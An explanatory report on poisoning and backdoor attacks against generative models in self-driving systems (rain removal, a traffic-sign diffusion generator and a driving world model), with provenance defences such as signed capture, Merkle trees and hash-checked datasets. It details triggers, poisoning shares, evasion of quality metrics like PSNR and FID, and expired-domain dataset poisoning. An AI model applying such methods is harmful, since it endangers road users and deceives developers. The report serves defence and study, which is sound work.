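# Countermeasures against the poisoning of generative models in autonomous driving

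## Generative models in self-driving systems and how they can be poisoned

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces data, such as images or video. Developers of self-driving cars use generative models to make synthetic training data and to predict how a traffic scene will unfold, and researchers also use them to clean up camera images. These models learn from examples, so anyone who can alter the examples can alter what the models learn, which is called poisoning. In *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Ding, Tian and colleagues trained a model to remove raindrops from camera images and used poisoned examples to make it also turn a red traffic light green in the images.

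### How the models work

An image restoration model turns a degraded image, such as a rainy one, into a clean one. It learns from pairs of rainy and clean images. For each pair, the network produces its own clean version of the rainy image, a loss function measures how much that version differs from the true clean image (the average absolute difference between pixels is a common choice), and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. Pairs are hard to get because nobody can photograph a street at the same moment both with and without rain. *Clear Roads, Clear Vision* (Galshetwar, Hambarde and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to add artificial rain streaks $S$ to a clean frame $B$, so that the rainy frame is $O = B + S$. One raindrop dataset instead contains 1,119 pairs made by photographing each scene through two identical panes of glass, one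 of them sprayed with water. Because nothing in the training procedure defines rain, the network learns whatever turns the first image of each pair into the second.

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step. During training, a real image $x$ is mixed with random noise $\varepsilon$ at a random strength, and the network learns to work back towards the image. In rectified flow, a variant of diffusion, the mixture is $x_t = (1-t)\varepsilon + t x$, where $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished image), and the network learns to predict $x - \varepsilon$, the direction from the noise to the image. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction. The driving simulator described in comma.ai's release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, takes 15 such steps per video frame. A text prompt, a map or the previous frames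 can steer the result. Diffusion is a technique, so a restoration model or a world model may also be a diffusion model.

A world model predicts the future of a scene from recent observations, usually together with an action such as a turn of the wheel. Some world models build the next frames by diffusion. Others chop video into discrete tokens and predict the next token, much as a language model does with words. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, write the arrangement in two lines:

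$$(H_{\text{fut}}, \hat{X}_{\text{fut}}) = F_\theta(X_{\text{ctx}}), \qquad \hat{A} = G_\phi(H_{\text{fut}}, c)$$

Here $X_{\text{ctx}}$ stands for the recent camera frames, $\hat{X}_{\text{fut}}$ for the predicted frames and $H_{\text{fut}}$ for the world model's internal representation of that future. The planner $G_\phi$ combines this representation with a route command $c$ to compute $\hat{A}$, the points the car should drive through. Because the planner uses $H_{\text{fut}}$ rather than the predicted video, the car can act on a predicted future that no person ever sees. Training pairs are very easy to make, because any recording can be split into earlier frames as the input and later frames as the target.

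### Where driving systems use them

An image restoration model would sit between the camera and the object detector, so that the detector receives an image of a dry-looking street. The public record from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this approach is mainly a research topic, although Ding and colleagues called it widely adopted. In *Global Modeling Matters* (2025), a rain-removal network with 0.72 million parameters helped a standard detector find cars, people and buses in 2,496 real rainy scenes. It helped slightly more than a rival network over thirty times its size. But Galshetwar and colleagues still list real-time video restoration, and restoration built together with perception, as future directions.

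Companies describe other remedies for bad weather. Waymo's *creating an all weather driver* (2025) describes how the robotaxi operator relies on heated, self-cleaning sensors and on radar and lidar (laser ranging) alongside its cameras. Arm's *The Future of the AI-Defined Vehicle* describes the chip designer's image signal processor, the hardware that turns raw sensor readings into a picture, which carmakers can tune to suit the perception network. Much academic work trains the detector itself to cope with rain and fog instead of restoring the image, as *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) notes. No carmaker or robotaxi company appears to have announced a generative restoration model in front of its perception system. However, neural networks are beginning to replace parts of conventional image signal processors, according to *Transitioning to the Neural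 ISP*, the abstract of a NeurIPS conference talk. A learned clean-up step could therefore reach cars inside a camera component without being called a generative model.

The British company Wayve built its GAIA models to produce synthetic video of near-collisions and sudden cut-ins, which are too rare or too dangerous to record, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how engineers specify the car's own motion, the other road users, the surroundings and the road, and GAIA-2 generates matching video for several cameras at once.

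Simulation is now the most active use of these models. Unlike a stock of synthetic clips, a simulator responds to the driving software. When the software acts, the world model generates what the cameras would then see, and the software acts again. Waymo (2026) introduced a world model that generates both camera and lidar data and can simulate a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Baidu's Apollo World, unveiled in November 2026, can produce up to 100,000 kilometres of simulated driving a day and already supports the company's robotaxi development, according to TechNode's *Baidu launches Apollo World model to train robotaxis in simulated environments* (2026). The carmaker XPENG upgraded its own X-World the same month, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Upgrades X-World With Virtual City and Real-Time Simulation* (2026). Wayve instead markets its newest GAIA model as a way to evaluate and validate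 its driving AI, as James (2025) describes in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*.

comma.ai has gone furthest. It makes driver-assistance software called openpilot, and its 2026 release ships a driving model that learned entirely inside a world model, a method that Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, had set out a year earlier. The world model generates the video and also suggests the actions that the driving model learns to imitate. It is both the road and the instructor.

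World models that run in the car itself and feed a planner, as in the two equations above, are still at the research stage, but there is some reason to expect their deployment. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report on a diffusion-based driving simulator, describes a driving policy made from the simulator's world model. The policy had a collision rate of 4.2% on a test dataset, compared with 6.9% for an earlier policy about five times as large, a result the report calls preliminary.

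For a defender, where a generative model is used matters as much as which model it is. A poisoned restoration model falsifies the car's view of its surroundings as it drives. A poisoned simulator runs only in the data centre, but it can train unsafe behaviour into the driving software, which then reaches every car that receives the next update. If developers also use the simulator for validation, it can hide that behaviour, because when a hazard disappears from the simulated scene, the test cannot show that the car would have failed to brake for it.

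### What counts as poisoning

Poisoning is tampering with training data so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. Three other problems resemble it, and each needs different countermeasures.

An adversarial example is an input crafted to fool a trained model, such as a road sign with carefully placed stickers. The attacker does not tamper with training, but exploits a weakness that ordinary training leaves in the model. Ding and colleagues point out that most early security work on generative models dealt with such inputs.

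Poisoning is deliberate, unlike ordinary data errors, which are mostly scattered and leave visible signs. NVIDIA's team removed such errors by discarding clips with sudden jumps in the car's recorded path, doubtful automatic labels or visual faults such as colour fringes. Poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, and a careful attacker's clip would have none of the faults that these filters detect.

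An attacker may also edit the weights of a finished model, which are the numbers set during training. A developer can detect this by comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, with the one recorded when training ended. A model trained on poisoned data passes this check because the attacker altered the data before the fingerprint was recorded, and the file has not changed since.

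Poisoning itself comes in two forms. Write $G$ for the generative model. Always-on poisoning teaches $G(\text{red light}) = \text{green light}$ wherever a red light appears. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, the trigger being the input feature that activates it:

$$G(\text{red light} \mid \text{trigger}) = \text{green light}, \qquad G(\text{red light} \mid \text{no trigger}) = \text{red light}$$

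An always-on fault that changes the colour of red lights will surface as soon as the test images contain red lights and someone checks their colour afterwards. Testing will catch a backdoor only if the developer happens to include its trigger, without knowing what it is. The trigger can look ordinary. Ding and colleagues give the example of a street sign reading "1st Ave", and the trigger in *BadDreamer* is a delivery rider in yellow.

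### Data paired with data

Most of what security researchers know about poisoning comes from classifiers, and it transfers poorly to generative models. A classifier trains on data paired with labels, such as a picture with the label "stop sign". Poisoned pairs can shift the boundary between labels so that the classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but its output still comes from a fixed list of labels. A generative model trains on data paired with other data, and the pairs themselves define the task. A single 704 by 1,280 pixel frame, the size NVIDIA's simulator produces, holds about 2.7 million colour values, and training can shape all of them.

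This allows an attacker to teach the network a second task. If some of the pairs show a red light in the rainy image and a green light in the clean one, the network learns to turn red lights green as well as to remove rain. Ding and colleagues call the second task a by-product goal and stress that it can be unrelated to the main task and leave it almost unaffected. They also poisoned a translation model, which otherwise translated normally but turned the English warning "Falling rock" into German for a speed limit of 100 km/h.

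The false output is also well formed, so a downstream detector that receives a clean image of a green light correctly reports a green light. People may never review the training data either. A human annotator might notice a wrong label on a stop sign, but comma.ai trains its world model on 2.5 million minutes of unlabelled video. The NVIDIA dataset contains about 21,500 hours, and someone watching eight hours every working day would need more than ten years to see the footage from a single camera.

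Paired data gives the defender one advantage, because a restoration model's input and output should show the same street with the same objects in the same states, and a program can compare them. A classifier's input and output can't be compared in this way. The advantage is weaker for a world model, since a correctly predicted future may differ from the present, for example when a rider leaves the frame.

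### How poisoned data gets in

Ding and colleagues describe three ways to poison a generative model. An insider, or a spy for a competitor, can add or replace training examples, most easily where the company keeps collecting new data from outside. An intruder can break into the training system, or the rented cloud servers behind it, and alter the data there. An attacker can also train a poisoned model, publish it and wait for a company with little money or expertise to download it, in which case the company's own data may be clean. The company usually fine-tunes the downloaded model, meaning it continues the training on its own examples, but in their experiments this did not fully remove the planted behaviour.

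An attacker can poison the data that companies take in from outside without any access to the companies themselves. The threat model of Shuai and colleagues assumes such an attacker, who slips a small share of altered video into the fine-tuning data but cannot change the planner's training labels or the software in the car. They observe that developers often adapt driving world models using external driving logs, open-source checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) or third-party pipelines.

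Current practice leaves openings of each kind for poisoning. comma.ai collects its training video from customers' cars and invites users to upload more. NVIDIA offers the weights of its simulator for download, which helps honest developers but also makes it normal to start from a downloaded world model. NVIDIA also used another company's language-and-vision model to write the text descriptions for its training clips, so a tampered captioning model would have given an attacker another way to poison the simulator. Waymo built its simulator on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from its sister company Google DeepMind, already trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo presents this breadth as its advantage over rivals who train only on their own road data, and for rare events it probably is. But it also means that Waymo's own fleet recorded only part of the model's training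 data. None of these arrangements is evidence of tampering.

### How researchers score the models

Four measures recur in the literature on poisoned driving models. The formulas for the three quality scores follow Galshetwar and colleagues.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares an output image with a reference image pixel by pixel:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

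MAX is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255, and MSE is the average squared difference between the two images. A higher PSNR is better. If a restored frame of 704 by 1,280 pixels is off by 5 everywhere, MSE is 25 and PSNR is 34.2 decibels. If a distant traffic lamp, ten pixels square, also changes from red to green, with two of its three colour channels wrong by 200, MSE rises to about 28 and PSNR falls to 33.7. The most important fact in the picture has changed, but PSNR has dropped by only half a decibel, and averaging over thousands of test images would hide even that.

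SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and averages the results:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

The $\mu$ terms are average brightness, the $\sigma^2$ terms measure contrast, $\sigma_{xy}$ measures how much the two patterns vary together, and the small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. A score of 1 means a perfect match. If a patch keeps its texture but brightens from 100 to 110, SSIM stays above 0.99. If blur halves its contrast, SSIM drops to about 0.8. SSIM therefore detects blur well, but many programs compute it on a greyscale copy, in which a red disc and a green disc of equal brightness are identical.

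Both scores need a reference image, and neither measures whether the car can still drive using the resulting image. In *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, Gupta (2024) similarly criticizes researchers working on bad weather for judging most clean-up methods by image quality rather than by how well a detector performs afterwards.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, serves where no reference exists, as with synthetic images. An image-recognition network converts a set of real images and a set of generated ones into lists of features, and FID compares the averages $\mu$ and the spreads $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

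$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and identical statistics give 0. With a single feature, real images averaging 0 with variance 1 and generated ones averaging 1 with variance 4 would give $1 + (1 + 4 - 4) = 2$. FID compares whole collections of images, so it cannot show that one rider is missing from one street. In *BadDreamer*, the clean world model scored 29.5 and the more heavily poisoned one 22.8, so a developer choosing between them on FID would have picked the poisoned model. Better metrics of this type may not be available soon. According to Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, no benchmark yet gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging world models in safety-critical use.

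The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. In testing their world model, Shuai and colleagues count a clip only if the rider is missing from all four predicted frames. If the rider disappears from all four frames in 30 of 40 triggered clips and from three frames in another five, the rate is 75%, because the five do not count. The rate means little without a baseline, since a clean model sometimes loses the rider too; their clean model did so in 18.8% of triggered clips. Researchers can compute the rate because they planted the trigger themselves. A developer who suspects a downloaded model can compute PSNR, SSIM and FID, but has no triggered inputs on which to measure the attack success rate, which would show whether the model is poisoned.

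## Three poisoned driving models that a defence must catch

Three research groups have poisoned models meant for driving. One model cleans camera images, another generates pictures of traffic signs, and the third predicts what happens next in a street scene. Because the models do different jobs, a defence that catches one may miss the others.

### The rain-removal case

Ding and colleagues worked with DeRaindrop, a network that removes raindrops from camera images by locating the pixels each drop obscures and filling them in. It is an earlier kind of generative model, trained alongside a second network that judged whether its output looked like a real photograph. The team's own copy of the study has "Poisoning Attack" in its title, but the SecureComm conference published it in October 2019 as *Trojan Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving* ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor).

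Ding and colleagues trained three poisoned versions of the network, altering 6.25% of the training images for each. One version turns red lights green wherever they appear. Another changes a speed limit sign from 30 to 80 km/h, also without a trigger. The third has a backdoor and turns red lights green only when a cartoon pattern appears beside them. The "1st Ave" street sign only illustrated a possible trigger, and the experiment did not use it. The test images were taken by cameras on vehicles and came from different datasets than the training images.

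The poisoning barely reduced image quality. Compared with a clean network, the version that always changed the lights scored 0.13% lower on SSIM and 0.66% lower on PSNR. The version with the trigger scored 0.35% and 1.56% lower. For a network that normally reaches a PSNR of 30 decibels, those PSNR losses are about 0.2 and 0.5 decibels. A company with tampered data would have trouble noticing even the larger loss, because it would have no clean network for comparison.

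The evidence that the lights changed is indirect. Ding and colleagues compared each lamp with a true green lamp, before and after the network had processed the image. In the always-on version, the SSIM score against the green lamp was nearly three times as high afterwards. The gain for the speed limit sign was only about 10%, presumably because signs for 30 and 80 differ in a single digit. These figures are averages, which would be similar whether every light had turned mostly green or most had turned completely green and a few had stayed red. The study gives no attack success rate, and it did not measure how an object detector or a planner responded to the altered images.

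The same attack also worked on two other kinds of model. A super-resolution network, which turns a small image into a sharper, larger one, learned to change traffic lights and signs after 20% of its training images were altered, and its PSNR fell by less than 0.2%. A translation model learned to render the English "trillion" as the German word for "millions", but only when the number in front of it was 2, and its translation score fell by 0.03%. All three models learn from pairs of data but otherwise have little in common, which suggests that the weakness comes from this way of training rather than from one particular network.

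Later research filled some of the gaps. In *I2I Backdoor* (2024), a poisoned denoising network produced images that fooled the classifiers and object detectors that processed them. The trigger was a calculated pixel pattern laid over the image rather than an object in the street. Work on super-resolution continued with *BadSR* (2025). The 2019 study is still the one that links the problem to a red light in front of a car, but it is best read as a demonstration that the attack is possible, and it gives little evidence of how reliably the attack would work on a current network.

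The main difficulty for a defender is that the change is so small. In the always-on version, the inserted lights covered only about 0.1% of the pixels in the training set, so a defence has to examine what the objects are and what state they are in. It also has to work quickly, because the restoration network runs while the car is moving. Ding and colleagues tried two existing defences, both designed for classifiers, but these did not solve the problem.

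### The sign-generator case

A poisoned model can also cause harm without being installed in a car. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, June 2026) describes a developer who needs more pictures of traffic signs and downloads a diffusion model that an attacker has trained and published. When the developer uses it to generate one class of sign, some of the pictures carry a small mark. The developer then trains a sign classifier on the pictures, and the classifier learns to respond to the mark.

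This attack uses two backdoors, one in a diffusion model and one that the model's pictures plant in a classifier. The diffusion model's trigger is a pattern in the random noise it turns into a picture. Earlier attacks of this type were rather impractical because an attacker cannot control that noise on someone else's computer. Aiken and colleagues built a model that some of the time produces pictures containing a mark from ordinary noise, without the trigger. The mark is the classifier's trigger, and an attacker could later put it on a real sign.

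Aiken and colleagues used a magenta square of 8 by 8 pixels as the mark because a program can count it easily, and they note that a real attacker could choose something subtler. They tested three variants:

- In the one-to-one variant, a request for the attacked class sometimes yields a marked sign of one other class, so the picture enters the training set under the wrong label.
- In the all-to-one variant, the marked and wrongly labelled signs come from all the classes, and the classifier learns to assign any marked sign to the attacked class.
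- In the same-class variant, the marked signs have the correct label, and the classifier learns to treat the mark as a feature of that class.

They ran these on two collections of signs. GTSRB is a standard German dataset with 43 classes. CALISA, which they introduced, has 40 classes of Canadian and American signs with 1,000 training images each. For each variant, they generated 1,000 pictures per class, trained a standard image classifier (a ResNet-50) on them, and tested it on signs with and without the mark. They used two samplers, which are procedures for turning noise into a picture. These were DDPM and the faster DDIM, which most users would probably prefer.

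| Dataset and variant | Marked pictures in attacked class, no trigger supplied (DDPM) | Classifier accuracy on unmarked signs (DDPM) | Attack success rate (DDPM) | Attack success rate (DDIM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, one-to-one | 22.3% | 97.8% | 80.3% | 98.5% |
| GTSRB, same-class | 11.5% | 98.3% | 28.4% | 17.6% |
| GTSRB, all-to-one | 6.2% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 79.0% |
| CALISA, one-to-one | 2.7% | 97.5% | 100% | 53.8% |
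| CALISA, same-class | 11.7% | 97.3% | 64.4% | 28.6% |
| CALISA, all-to-one | 18.4% | 97.5% | 86.9% | 96.5% |

A classifier trained on clean data reached 98.2% accuracy on both collections. The poisoned classifiers lost less than one percentage point with DDPM and at most 2.2 points with DDIM. On marked signs, the clean classifier gave the attacker's answer only 3.9% of the time for GTSRB and 2.5% for CALISA. The poisoned generators had slightly better FID than clean ones in all six DDPM settings. A developer who checked the generator with FID and the classifier with ordinary test images would find nothing wrong with either.

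The attack requires very few marked pictures. In the one-to-one variant on CALISA, 2.7% of the attacked class would be about 27 pictures in a training set of 40,000, and the attack on the classifier trained on that set succeeded every time. With the DDIM sampler, the attack success rate fell to 53.8%, even though the share of marked pictures was slightly higher (3.9%). Aiken and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the sampler rather than chance.

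The one-to-one attack was also imprecise in a way that the table doesn't show. The mark was meant to affect only one class of sign, but the classifiers often misread marked signs of other classes too. Aiken and colleagues conclude that their method works for all-to-one attacks but is not yet suitable for one-to-one attacks on downstream classifiers. This is a failure for an attacker who wants to target one class, but on the road it means that the mark could cause classifiers to misread more kinds of sign.

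The study trained its classifiers on generated pictures and gave them cropped signs rather than whole street scenes. Most developers would mix generated pictures with real ones, which would dilute the marked samples, but the study did not measure how much this would weaken the attack. It also did not test a marked sign in front of a camera.

Even so, deleting the diffusion model does not help once the classifier has learned the mark. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in simulators, one poisoned generator can produce many poisoned training examples and contaminate driving or robot software that was never exposed to the original attack. A defence therefore has to act before the generated data is used for training, or the developer needs records of which later models learned from it. Aiken and colleagues tried a published defence that searches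 for the noise trigger, but it left a lot of inspection to a human.

### The world-model case

Shuai and colleagues poisoned a model whose output goes to a planner. They fine-tuned VaViM, an open-source video model that predicts the next frames of a drive, on clips from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Each clip has four recent frames followed by four future ones. They then froze the video model and trained its companion planner, VaVAM, on unaltered records of how the human driver had steered.

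The video model learned to predict that an oncoming delivery rider in yellow will disappear, leaving an empty road, and the planner plans for that empty road. Shuai and colleagues counted the planner as driving on when its path continued forward but it should have yielded. Unless noted otherwise, the table gives their results for clips in which the rider, or the control object that replaced it, is visible in all four past frames.

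| Video model and object in view | Object missing from all predicted frames | Planner drove on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% of windows poisoned, yellow rider | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow rider in some or all frames | 78.4% | 75.3% | 64.8% |
| 5% poisoned, rider in blue | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
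| 5% poisoned, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

Once the rider had vanished from the predicted frames, the planner drove on about 93% of the time (86.2 divided by 92.5). On ordinary clips, the poisoned system planned slightly better paths than the clean one, with an error of 33.8 against 37.2. There is no obvious reason why poisoning should improve this score or the FID, and the difference may come from variation between training runs.

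The paper never states how many clips the percentages are based on. An appendix lists 28 triggered validation windows for the model with 5% poisoning and 14 for the model with 2.5%. But 28 windows cannot produce the reported 92.5%, since 26 out of 28 is 92.9% and 25 out of 28 is 89.3%. A set of 80 would fit eight of the nine percentages in the first three rows that describe a yellow rider in every frame. The exception is 90.3%, because 72 out of 80 is 90.0% and 73 out of 80 is 91.3%.

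If there were 80 clips, the statistical uncertainty range would be roughly 85% to 97% for the poisoned model's rate and 12% to 29% for the clean model's. Even with only 28 clips, the gap would be far too large to be chance, so the effect is probably real in this system, but the decimal places mean very little. The poisoning share is also imprecise. The appendix counts 1,707 poisoned windows per training pass, which is 5% of the training and validation windows together but 6.1% of the training windows alone.

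The riders are digital insertions in recorded footage, so the model could have learned to recognise traces of the editing instead of yellow riders. Shuai and colleagues made the clips with the blue rider in the same way, and those produced a much lower rate, which counts against that explanation. But the rates for the control objects, 34.2% and 39.9%, are still about twice the clean model's 18.8% for the yellow rider. Similar objects therefore seem to trigger the backdoor some of the time. It is hard to say how often, since the paper gives no clean-model rate for the blue rider or the bicycle.

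The tests were also open-loop, meaning that the planner proposed a path for a recorded clip but no car followed it. In a closed-loop test, the car would follow the path, and the planner would receive new frames as the rider came closer. The planner might then correct itself, or it might fail again at each step because the trigger would still be in view. Shuai and colleagues did not measure collisions, although they write in one caption that the straight path results in one. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also interpret the evidence as showing an effect on the planned path but not on actual driving.

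The experiment covers one open-source system, one front camera and one trigger. A car with radar or lidar would have another chance to notice the rider, unless its planner depended entirely on the video model. There is some evidence that the problem is wider. *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in three other systems that act through a world model, using simulated control and robot tasks. With no trigger in the scene, the poisoned systems kept at least 98.8% of their normal performance. When a magenta sphere appeared, they moved towards the attacker's chosen action, and they could continue with it after the sphere had gone. These tests were closed-loop, so the systems' actions changed what they saw next. However, the attackers controlled the whole training process, not just a small share of the data.

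A defender who examines only the planner will find correct labels and unmodified code, so the check has to cover the video model or its link to the planner. The defender can start with the predicted frames, but a complete defence would also need some assurance that they agree with the internal representation. Screening the training clips is difficult too, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an authentic future recording can still be a bad training target if it does not belong with the past shown before it. A reviewer who judges the frames one at a time could approve every frame of such a clip.

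### What a defender can see without the trigger

A developer can in principle detect the poisoned sign generator from its normal output, because marked pictures appear there even when nobody supplies a trigger. At a rate of 2.7%, the lowest in the table, someone who looks at 100 pictures of the attacked class has about a 94% chance of seeing at least one marked picture. But the developer doesn't know which class that is. If the 100 pictures come at random from all 40 classes of CALISA, the chance falls to between 6% and 7%, and looking at 100 from every class means looking at 4,000.

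A reviewer may also see a marked picture without recognising it as poisoned. A magenta square is conspicuous, but a mark that resembled a sticker, a scratch or a patch of dirt would look like the variety that developers want from synthetic data. In the same-class variant even the label is correct, so the reviewer would have to notice that one harmless-looking detail appears too often in one class of sign.

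The cartoon-triggered rain-removal network and the poisoned world model pose the opposite problem. Their planted behaviour, such as turning a red light green or removing a rider from the road, would be easy to see, but it normally appears only with the trigger.

The world model is a partial exception because it also responds to blue riders and yellow bicycles. A tester who did not know that yellow delivery riders were the trigger might still notice cyclists disappearing too often. But a single disappearance would not prove that the model was poisoned, because the clean model sometimes loses riders too.

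## Recording and authenticating where training data and models come from

A backdoor may never show in a model's normal output, so developers have good reason to keep poisoned data and models out from the start. One way is to use provenance, a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and what happened to it afterwards.

Cryptography can support the claims that a particular camera took a photograph of a green traffic light and that nobody has altered it since, but it cannot support the claim that the photograph shows an ordinary junction as a car would normally find it, because a camera will sign a picture of whatever is in front of it.

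The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) acknowledges this limit in guidance on AI data security written with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies in the United States, Britain and New Zealand. The guidance recommends content credentials, which are signed details about a media file's origin and edits, but cautions that credentials alone do not show whether the content is "true".

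### From the camera to the car

The record begins with a hash, the cryptographic fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 32 bytes whatever the size of the file, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. The camera hashes each recording $x$ and signs the hash with a private key $sk$, a secret number that ideally never leaves the camera's hardware. Anyone with the matching public key $pk$ can then check the signature $\sigma$:

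$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(H(x)), \qquad \text{Verify}_{pk}(H(x), \sigma) = \text{true}$$

If the file has changed, or if a different key signed it, the check fails.

The best-known format for signed capture is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. According to *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), it was a response to deepfakes, was first widely used in photography and journalism, and is attractive for training data as well. For generative models, the developer also has to hash each pair of data as a unit, because the pairs define the model's task, or, for a world model, hash the whole sequence of frames in order. Otherwise an attacker could combine authentic pictures into false pairs, and every individual signature would still be valid.

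The developer next has to fix the contents of the whole dataset, and a Merkle tree does this with a single hash. The program hashes every record, joins the hashes two by two, hashes each joined pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. The developer signs the root. To prove later that a record $x$ belongs to the set, the developer supplies the neighbouring hash $s_k$ at each level $k$, and the checker works up the tree:

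$$p_0 = H(x), \qquad p_{k+1} = H(p_k \,\|\, s_k)$$

The sign $\|$ means joining two codes, in whichever order they have in the tree. The last result must equal the signed root.

Shuai and colleagues fine-tuned their world model on 28,130 training records. A hash tree for these records needs 15 levels, since 14 levels hold only $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ records and 15 hold 32,768. The proof for any one record therefore takes 15 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 480 bytes, compared with about 900,000 bytes for a list of all the hashes. Proofs hardly grow with the dataset. If comma.ai cut its 2.5 million minutes of video into one-minute records, each proof would need 22 hashes, or 704 bytes. But a poisoned clip that was already in the set when the developer signed the root would also have a valid proof.

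Training data rarely reaches the model exactly as the camera recorded it. Engineers crop it, resize it and add artificial rain, and each of these operations changes the hash. The developer therefore needs a log in which every entry $e_j$ gives the hash before the operation, the operation and its settings, the hash after it, and the signature of the person responsible. Each link of the log also includes the one before:

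$$c_j = H(c_{j-1} \,\|\, e_j)$$

If the entries in a record are chained together, nobody can rewrite an old entry without changing every later link. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a signed, append-only record of this kind, with a new entry for each resized, cropped or flipped version that the developer keeps. The in-toto software framework lets the owner of a process specify who should carry out each step and in what order, and then check that they did.

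An auditor can check a repeatable operation by running it again. If the log records the random seed for artificial rain, the auditor can generate the same streaks, add them to the clean image and compare the result's hash with that of the original rainy image. The hashes would not match if someone had also added a red light to the rainy image. This doesn't work for steps that depend on human judgement, such as labelling.

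A training record then links the root of the dataset to the training code, the settings and the hash of the finished weights. Many companies already use experiment trackers to record such details, but Spoczynski and colleagues point out that these tools usually do not authenticate what they record. Their system, Atlas, collects the details during training. It uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware that can provide evidence of which software is running inside it, and keeps the results in a tamper-evident log. They cite earlier work in which such environments slowed the fine-tuning of language models such as Llama 2 by less than 10%. The joint guidance adds that developers should check the database's certificate whenever a training run opens it. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the database.

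Before the car loads a model, its software hashes the file and checks the developer's signature against a public key stored in the vehicle. A simulator or a sign generator never reaches the car, so the data centre has to make the same check. *Sentry* (2025) describes a typical format for models and datasets from public hosting sites. A statement lists the files and their hashes, an envelope around it carries the signature, and anyone can look up the signature in a public log. The Open Source Security Foundation runs a project for signing models. However, a signature on a finished model does not show which data went into it. The joint guidance recommends signatures that can withstand quantum computers, which matters for cars that may stay on the road for fifteen years.

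*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) reviews the main formats for provenance records and finds that a signed record may establish how a file was built, which steps it went through or which components a system contains. It argues that none of these records should automatically count as proof that the system is safe.

In driving, the most familiar link in the chain is the check inside the vehicle. Carmakers routinely sign software updates, and vehicle regulations in many countries require them to protect updates from tampering. Evidence on the rest of the chain comes mostly from other fields. Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on two small text models, and the studies of training proofs discussed below used language models. This work does not show how well signed capture or training records would work for a fleet of cars that uploads video every day, or how many driving companies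 already use them. Storage should not be an obstacle, since the hashes for comma.ai's 2.5 million one-minute records would fit into 80 megabytes. Protecting a key in every camera and getting every supplier and labelling firm to keep the log would probably be harder.

### Data that changes after publication

Hashes work best against an attacker who alters data after someone else has listed it. Many of the largest image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and put new pictures at the old addresses. Anyone who downloads the collection later then gets the attacker's pictures instead of the harmless ones its compilers saw.

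Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could control 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Older collections tend to contain more expired domains, but when COYO-700M came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. The researchers bought several domains from each of ten datasets and returned an error message instead of pictures. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

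In an offline test, they also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and a model trained on the collection then misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials. They searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

The remedy is to publish a SHA-256 hash of each picture along with its address. The downloader hashes what it receives and discards anything that doesn't match. This stops the attack completely if the list's maintainers are honest and computed the hashes before the attacker took over the address. Six of the datasets now come with such hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download tool.

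Rejecting every picture whose hash has changed discards usable data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in an older collection, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million had the same hash, so a strict check would discard 62% of those still available. Most of the discarded pictures had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing them. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that matches one. Hashes are also useless if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets had published hashes for years, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each included a check.

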